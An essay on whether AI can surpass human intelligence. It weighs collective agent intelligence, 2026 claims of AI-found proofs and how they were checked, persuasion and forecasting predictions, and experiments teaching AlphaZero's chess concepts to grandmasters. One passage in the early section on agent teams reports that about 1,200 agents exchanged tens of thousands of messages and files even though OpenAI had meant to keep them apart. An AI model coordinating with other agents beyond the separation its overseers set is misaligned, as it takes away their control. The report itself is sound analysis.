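In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single machine mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and law let institutions outlast their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, as part of an accounting system that was, in effect, more intelligent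 than he was.

They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. Each copy could do the same with its own part. They therefore think developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles such as judge and jury, as into the agents themselves.

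The history is a good reason to take groups seriously, but it may not apply to machines. People had to cooperate partly because nobody can read every book or add more neurons, and knowledge dies with the person who has it. A developer can build a larger model, train it on most of the available text and keep it indefinitely. Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who also worked on the study of debates inside reasoning models, present those debates as evidence that intelligence is social, but the debates are equally good evidence that one model can do without a group.

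Evans and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that AI developers have used almost none of what researchers have learned from a century of studying human teams. Today's results may therefore reflect crude team design. When Kim, Gu and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, one of the two models they tested did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though this doesn't measure the quality of their work. Human organisations would run into similar limits if everyone had to talk to everyone else. Seven people can form 21 pairs, but 1,200 can form 719,400, which is why large companies have departments and managers.

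Agents can sometimes organise on that scale without anyone designing a structure for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files around the time of the July attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. This counts against Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's claim that AI systems do not cooperate. It is not evidence that the group was more intelligent than its members, because nobody gave one agent working alone the same task and computing power.

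It is also not evidence of collective superintelligence, which would require a comparison with human organisations across many fields. In terms of the collective brain, AI agents are already well placed to connect with one another and to copy exactly what others know. They vary much less than people, who grow up in different places and learn from different mistakes. Developers could add variety by letting agents learn from different work, but the agents would then need a way to tell which of their new ideas were good.

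## AI results that no person had reached before

An AI that only copied what people had already done would never solve a problem that nobody had solved. In 2026, AI companies said their systems had solved hundreds of such problems, mostly in mathematics. To judge such a claim, it helps to know whether the result is correct, whether someone had already found it, how much people contributed and how much computing it took.

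These are the main claims in mathematics:

- At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, on problems that had seen no real progress for at least a decade.
- On September 1, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Astra solved two of them on a fixed budget and five across all attempts.
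- On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had settled whether the standard equations for fluids can break down. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.
- On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model.
- On October 26, it said that a model had solved the first half of another of the seven, the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns equations that physicists use to describe subatomic particles.
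- On November 20, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he and Claude had found.

### Whether the results are correct

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take months. A quicker way is to rewrite the proof as code in the programming language Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics.

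The kernel checks the proof, but people still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would notice this mistake immediately, but other statements are much harder to read. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean experts have checked.

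Buzzard counts 290 results in the October manuscripts that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The manuscripts without Lean code are even less certain. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after publication because of a sign error, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised fourteen others.

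The Navier–Stokes proof passed Lean's checks. But soon after its release, the physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think any person had completely verified the 166-page paper (Science News, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

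OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the Yang–Mills proof, and on November 10 they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not made public.

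Alpöge's proof has had the most thorough check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced on November 21 that dozens of people had compiled his 17 million lines of code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the Riemann Hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, so an error in one checker is unlikely to affect the result. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities had already confirmed the statement when some press reports said that nobody outside Alpöge's team had done so.

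SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten August results had been through peer review. In June, the International Mathematical Union had endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The Next Web reports that the declaration objects to companies announcing results through press releases instead of through peer review.

This objection is now somewhat weaker as a concern about correctness, because Lean checks proofs more thoroughly than referees do. But referees also judge whether a result is new and worth knowing, which Lean cannot do.

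### Whether someone had already found them

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but a system that only imitates people could be expected to do it if it had been trained on enough text.

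Epoch AI's benchmark makes it much less likely that an AI's solution repeats one a person had already found. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom picked its 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Specialists are less likely to have overlooked an existing solution to a problem they have studied closely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, as of late October, no model it had tested had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and nobody is known to have solved any of the 68 by then. The models had no internet access during the test, but they could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022.

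OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem on September 1, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven prize problems. It later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained drafts of their work. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), he said he got no answer, though he made no accusation. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but admits that it may have improved its models partly with anonymised data about how the two mathematicians used its products.

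OpenAI's agents probably did not copy the proof itself. When OpenAI contacted the pair, it learned that they had solved only a simpler problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity but an outside force acts on it. The agents had also solved a version of that problem with no outside force. The rumour still helped, because hearing that someone had solved the problem gave OpenAI a good reason to spend a lot of money on it.

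### How much people contributed

The amount of human involvement varied a great deal. OpenAI says that its model produced the mathematical arguments in the August results and that people used the same model to turn them into papers. It told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI has not published the prompts, although Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to do so.

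People were much more involved in the Navier–Stokes effort. OpenAI's researchers told some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. When the agents solved the simpler problem without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems and showed them that solution. They also collected the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The final proof came from a group that had received this help.

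For the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reports that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his summary of them might make no sense. This suggests that Claude did more than fill in the details of a plan and that the proof counts against the ceiling claim, though Alpöge's account is the only one available.

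Choosing the problem may be the most valuable human contribution. One of the August results, that non-sofic groups exist, settled a central open question in algebra. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that two models already available to the public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have since proved it too, in ordinary chats. They could apparently have done so earlier if someone had asked. But whoever asked afterwards knew that a model could solve the problem, which nobody knew before August.

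### How much computing it took

OpenAI put the cost of finding the ten August solutions at roughly $2,000, which covers only the successes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company also tried other major problems without success and did not say how many.

Epoch AI published the missing figures for its own benchmark. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. The other four models solved nothing. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems:

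| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. The benchmark also makes the task harder by requiring proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, the written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

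By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed about 4,000 problems for that release and got 372 families of related results, or about one family for every eleven problems.

The ceiling claim compares machines with people who have done the same amount of thinking, so the amount of computing behind a result also affects how strongly it counts against the claim. The Navier–Stokes effort used up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is close to 100 billion words. A mathematician who wrote 5,000 words of mathematical work every day would need more than 50,000 years to produce as much. Perhaps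 a thousand good mathematicians could also have solved the problem in fifty years, so this result is weak evidence against a ceiling.

The October results are stronger evidence because they took less computing, an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each. If one model was writing 100 tokens a second, that comes to about 800,000 words, or a little over five months' work for the same mathematician. If ten lines of reasoning were running at once, it comes to about four and a half years' work. Specialists have almost certainly spent longer than that on the best-known of these problems without solving them.

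These conversions are crude, since people do a lot of thinking they never write down. Some of the 4,000 problems may also have had little attention. Epoch AI's results are less open to that objection, because Bloom chose problems whose solutions would be worth publishing in a good journal if a person had found them. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for at most $271 each, which is hard to explain by speed alone.

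### Outside mathematics

Other sciences have nothing as decisive as a proof checker, and there the evidence is much weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

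If the Copenhagen group is right, it had already done part of the work. Claude could still have added something, such as a connection that the group had missed. Checking this would require comparing what the group told Claude with Claude's output. In mathematics, a correct proof is valuable no matter where the first idea came from, but a claim to have discovered an enzyme depends heavily on who knew what and when.

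AI research is easier to study because the experiments run on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

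Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the result is consistent with reinforcement learning, where models improve fastest when a program can score their attempts. A program can check whether code runs, but deciding whether an experiment answers an interesting question takes judgement.

### A prediction made in advance

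People who doubt that AI can surpass humans can usually explain a new result after the fact, so predictions made in advance are a better test of their view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human limits are rarely severe enough in real tasks for AI to leave people far behind, as it has in chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

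The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

It is less clear whether the donors acted against their own self-interest. Donating leaves people with less money, but those who give to a cause they care about may be glad they did. A stricter test would be to persuade people to do something they later regret, but that would be hard to study ethically. Some of the advantage may also come from speed. Hackenburg and others found in 2025 that chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their replies with information, and no canvasser can recall relevant facts as fast.

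AI has done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament in which people estimate the probabilities of future events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, and an AI has reportedly won a Cup since. The Cup is a less direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because many of its questions are unrelated to geopolitics and entrants mostly compete as individuals, many of them amateurs. With hundreds of entrants and a limited number of questions, the winner also needs some luck. A fair test would put an AI against a team of experienced forecasters on a large number of geopolitical questions and give the team the same simple tools.

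### What the imitation view can still say

Someone who holds the imitation view can accept that all these proofs are correct and still argue that AI only recombines what people have written, on a scale no person could manage. Recombination can lead to discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers that nobody had linked before. One described what fish oil does to the blood, and the other described blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. A small trial later found that fish oil helped some patients.

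But if combining known axioms and rules of logic counts as recombination, then human mathematics is recombination too, as Turing's answer to Lovelace implies. A more useful version of the claim would be that AI combines existing methods but never invents new ones.

There is some evidence that AI results depend on earlier human work. The proof of one half of the Yang–Mills problem builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, expects the other half to take much longer because there is no comparable work to build on.

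AI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May suggests that AI can do more than imitate people. By August, OpenAI could list five papers that developed the idea further, including one by Bloom and three colleagues that disproved another well-known conjecture. The disproof evidently contained something that specialists had lacked, although that could have been an unexpected combination of familiar methods. Mathematicians will have to work through many more of these proofs to know how often AI invents anything.

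Another reply, plausible in several cases, is that people would have found these results eventually. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," Witten told Mint. According to Quanta Magazine, a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo began to change mathematicians' minds about whether fluid equations could break down. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force, but they had not yet released a calculation the proof depends on.

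This reply defends the reach claim, which no result so far has refuted, but it doesn't rescue the ceiling claim.

### Training a model on the past

One way to test whether AI can do more than recombine existing ideas is to train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis has suggested stopping the training text at 1911 and asking the model to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

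Epoch AI's benchmark already works a little like this, because no solution was known when the models finished training. But a historical test has the advantage that we know how people made the discovery and roughly how long it took. Researchers could include some discoveries that joined existing findings, like Swanson's, and others that needed a new concept, like Einstein's. If a model made only the first kind, that would support the reply that AI only recombines what people already know. If it made both kinds with less thinking than people had needed, anyone who still called this recombination would have to call Einstein's work recombination too.

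In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues reported a simple version of the test in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained a small program on the abstracts of materials science papers, and it represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appeared near it. The researchers then ranked materials by how close the numbers for their names were to those for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity.

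To see whether the rankings could predict discoveries, the researchers repeated this using only abstracts published before a given year. The top 50 materials were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. The program had no understanding of physics and used only patterns in what people had already written, so text can evidently contain hints of discoveries that nobody has made yet. This supports the recombination reply. However, the program predicted what scientists would study, which is easier than predicting what would work.

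Training a whole language model on old text is harder. To study history, researchers in Zurich and Cologne have built models with about four billion weights, trained only on text written before a cutoff of 1913 or later. Even a modern model of that size is poor at research physics, so we would learn little if one of these failed to find general relativity. Today's largest models are trained on trillions of tokens, and far less text than that survives from before 1911.

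Leaks are another problem. A single modern preface in a scanned book, or one misdated document, could reveal the answer. The question can also reveal too much, since asking a model whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time gives it Einstein's main idea. A fair test would give it only the puzzles that physicists knew about, such as the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and leave it to decide which of them mattered.

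Even a perfect version of the test couldn't refute the reach claim, because it would use only discoveries that people had already made.

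## Whether people could understand everything a superintelligence finds

Someone who holds the reach claim can accept that machines will think faster and remember more than people. They deny only that a machine could have an idea that people could not understand, no matter how much time they had.

One way to test whether a superintelligence can find ideas that people couldn't is to see whether people can understand what it finds. If they can't understand an idea even when a machine shows it to them, they presumably couldn't have found it themselves. But people who do understand an idea might still have been unable to find it, just as most of us can follow a detective's reasoning without being able to solve the case.

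### The pencil-and-paper argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) responds to the worry that machines might one day surpass people as far as people surpass insects. He argues that all thinking is computation and that the human brain is a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. He concludes that people can think anything a machine can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can make up the difference in both.

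The argument has five steps:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. Every computation is a series of simple steps, such as reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol.
3. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough time can carry out each step.
4. So a person can carry out any computation, including every thought a superintelligence has.
5. So no thought is closed to people.

Turing made the third point in 1948, when he wrote that a person with paper, pencil and eraser who strictly follows rules is in effect a universal machine. Searle and Penrose would reject the first step. But if thinking is not computation, computers may not be able to think at all, so this objection doesn't support the view that they will have thoughts beyond ours.

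The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* applies the argument to the whole scientific community. It describes a hypothetical brain made of 100,000 very able human-level minds, each running 100 times faster than a person. In a year, it would do as much thinking as 100,000 people do in a century. The essay calls this brain a "hyperhuman intellect" but argues that those people could have understood everything it would understand, "given enough centuries".

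The essay also predicts that knowledge will follow "the same track" with AI as without it, only sooner. This is a stronger claim than that people could reach every idea AI reaches, because they might reach those ideas in a different order, or never look for some of them. The essay's reason is that AI will consist entirely of human ideas, but that doesn't imply anything about the order of discoveries. AlphaGo Zero is a small counterexample, because it learned some of the basics of Go unusually late.

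### Carrying out steps without understanding them

The weakest part of the argument is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Someone can add up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and get 5,050 without seeing why. Someone who notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make 50 pairs, each adding up to 101, gets the same answer and understands it.

Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, separates giving good answers from understanding them. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write replies as good as a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or his replies. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the man is only part of a larger system, which includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system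 understands Chinese.

The Chinese room is a problem for the pencil-and-paper argument whether Searle or his critics are right. Searle says nothing in the room understands Chinese, and his critics say the system does, but both accept that the man doesn't. A person working through a superintelligence's thoughts by hand would be in the same position as the man.

They would also be very slow. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion multiplications and as many additions to produce one token. Someone who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years. A twelve-word sentence would take about a million years, so in practice they could not follow the thought behind it.

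With unlimited time, a person could find any proof by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. The reach claim is therefore true of every provable theorem, but the reason has little to do with human intelligence.

Deutsch would answer that technology can supply the speed, and that people have used technology to think since they invented writing. This is a fair answer when the technology is a notebook, but it is less convincing if a machine has to do nearly all of the thinking, because it is then unclear in what sense the person has understood anything.

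On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether the theory is refuted by the fact that some people struggle with tasks much simpler than quantum computing. Deutsch replied that brain damage can limit a person's hardware, but that a difficulty affecting 24% of the population must be due to software. He said that we don't know enough about the brain yet, so his confidence seems to come from the theory itself.

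A better defence is that understanding an idea rarely requires every step that led to it. The trick with the pairs replaces 99 additions with one multiplication, and a superintelligence's discovery might have a similarly short explanation. But some truths may have no short explanation. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Later mathematicians reduced the number of cases to 633, but nobody has found a proof that people can comfortably check by hand.

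If no short proof exists, a superintelligence won't find one. But a mind that could consider 633 cases at once might understand a proof with that many as easily as we understand one with three.

### Ideas that might be closed to us

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called this kind of limit "cognitive closure". A type of mind is closed to an idea if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead to that idea. McGinn noted that monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and people things that monkeys can't. It would be a remarkable coincidence if no possible mind could grasp things that people can't.

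McGinn's own example was how the brain produces consciousness. We find experiences by looking inward and brain cells by examining a brain, but neither method shows us both. He thought that we might therefore never form the concept that connects them, even if the connection is natural and another kind of mind would find it easy to understand.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, so it isn't baffled by them. People are in a different position because they do understand McGinn's question. This is a good reply to McGinn's example, but it doesn't address ideas so far beyond us that we can't ask about them.

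Bostrom's account of quality superintelligence also allows for ideas that people couldn't understand. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, describes it as able to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. Bostrom pointed out that particular talents depend on particular brain circuits. People with congenital amusia, for example, can be highly intelligent but unable to recognise a simple tune, and thinking for longer doesn't help. There may be other talents that no human has, and we wouldn't notice that we lacked them.

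Bostrom also argued that each of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things. By that standard, people can reach anything a superintelligence can if they can build one. This version of the reach claim is hard to deny, but it would be true even if nobody understood what the machine found.

### Whether language and writing make the difference

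The main reply to the comparison with animals is that people have crossed a threshold that rats and monkeys have not. With language and writing, a person can follow any set of instructions, record the results and build on them later, which no other animal can do. Computers have a similar threshold. A basic pocket calculator can't run other machines' programs, but any two universal computers can run each other's, and differ only in speed and memory.

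The Foresight Institute essay cites John von Neumann's idea of a "complexity barrier". Below a critical level of complexity, machines can build only simpler machines, while above it they can build more complex ones. The essay suggests there may likewise be a minimum level of intelligence for taking part in science.

Deutsch thinks the difference lies in how people imitate. To copy a new and complicated behaviour, such as making a fire, the learner has to guess what each action is for. He says no other living ape can do this, but our ancestors could before modern humans evolved. They then made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas. If he is right, brains that evolved to preserve knowledge of clothes and campfires were later able to understand quantum physics.

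Good notation also lets people reason about things they can't imagine. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but each corner can be written as four digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

These are good reasons to think that human understanding can extend very far. They can't show that it has no limit, because the examples are all ideas that people came to understand. The threshold for computers is also about which programs they can run, and the Chinese room argument suggests that running a program is not the same as understanding it.

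### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Games offer more direct evidence, because programs have been far better than people at chess and Go for years. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people didn't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

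AlphaZero compares many lines of play before it moves. The researchers took the line it preferred and a line it rejected, and looked for a list of numbers, v, such that

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line) at every step

- z is the network's internal activity at that step.
- v · z is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in v and z and adding up the products. It measures how strongly the concept is present.

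The researchers looked for lists of mostly zeros, so that each would represent a single idea. They sometimes reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoided.

They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original concepts.

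The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

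In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination goes against the usual advice about protecting valuable pieces.

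Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had only four players, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for odd-looking moves, although top players do that anyway. A comparison group that studied unrelated but equally strange puzzles would have helped to test that explanation.

The larger problem for the reach claim is how the researchers chose the concepts. They showed the grandmasters only concepts that another program had learned from a small number of examples. The grandmasters' success supports the reach claim for concepts like those, but leaves open whether people could learn the others.

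The 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts that the test rejected are not necessarily beyond human understanding. Some may have applied to only one position, and the student may have already known others. The student was also a weaker version of AlphaZero, and people may find different concepts difficult.

Another chess network seems to rely increasingly on concepts unlike ours as it processes a position. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength. This shows that the network's concepts differ from ours, but not that we couldn't learn them.

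### What Go players learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied a whole profession. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. The score for a move is

quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

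If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97%.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before then, a move that left a known sequence was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was only about 0.1 points worse.

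Some of this was copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the share of human moves matching a program's choice has risen steeply since 2017. But Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose after the twentieth move, when almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players must therefore have learned something more general than a list of moves.

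*Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players with access to the new software improved significantly, while players serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. This comparison helps show whether the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. The review also reports that the gains levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. If the ratings are comparable, the best person would win about one game in 1,600. Much of the gap comes from the program's search, since its network alone would rate below the best people, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people can't grasp everything the program knows. A player could understand every idea in the program and still lose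 because they can't examine thousands of positions before each move.

### Proofs that are hard to follow

People can take as long as they need to study a machine's work in mathematics. Two weeks after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians generally believed it was correct but had learned little from it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans".

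The complaint continued on October 29, when leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London. Many of them criticised AI companies for their secrecy, according to Hindustan Times, which describes the flood of AI papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

Still, a few months of difficulty is weak evidence that a result is beyond human understanding. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts took until about 2006 to work through it, even though a person wrote it. People have already built on some AI results, such as the disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May.

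People may struggle to understand an AI's proof because it is badly written rather than because its ideas are too hard. A proof checker gives a correct proof the same score whether or not it is readable, so training on such scores doesn't reward clear explanation. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". A superintelligence might also be a much better teacher than today's models, in which case people could understand more of its work than they can of theirs.

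### What would count against the reach claim

The claim that people could understand everything a superintelligence finds is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that people needed more time. A version limited to what people can learn in a working lifetime would be easier to test.

Researchers could repeat the chess experiment with concepts chosen at random from all those shown to improve AlphaZero's play, including ones the student program failed to learn. They could give the players years to study and the best explanations and notation anyone could devise. If the players failed to learn a few unrelated concepts, the most likely reason would be poor teaching. But if they could learn concepts that combined up to six features of a position but always failed with seven or more, no matter how long they studied, that would suggest a real limit on human understanding.

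The evidence would be stronger if a program that started at the players' level learned the same concepts without calculating more than the players did, because then speed could not explain the difference. Deutsch could still reply that the players lacked the right notation, as everyone did before algebra. That reply would become less convincing each time a new notation failed to help them.
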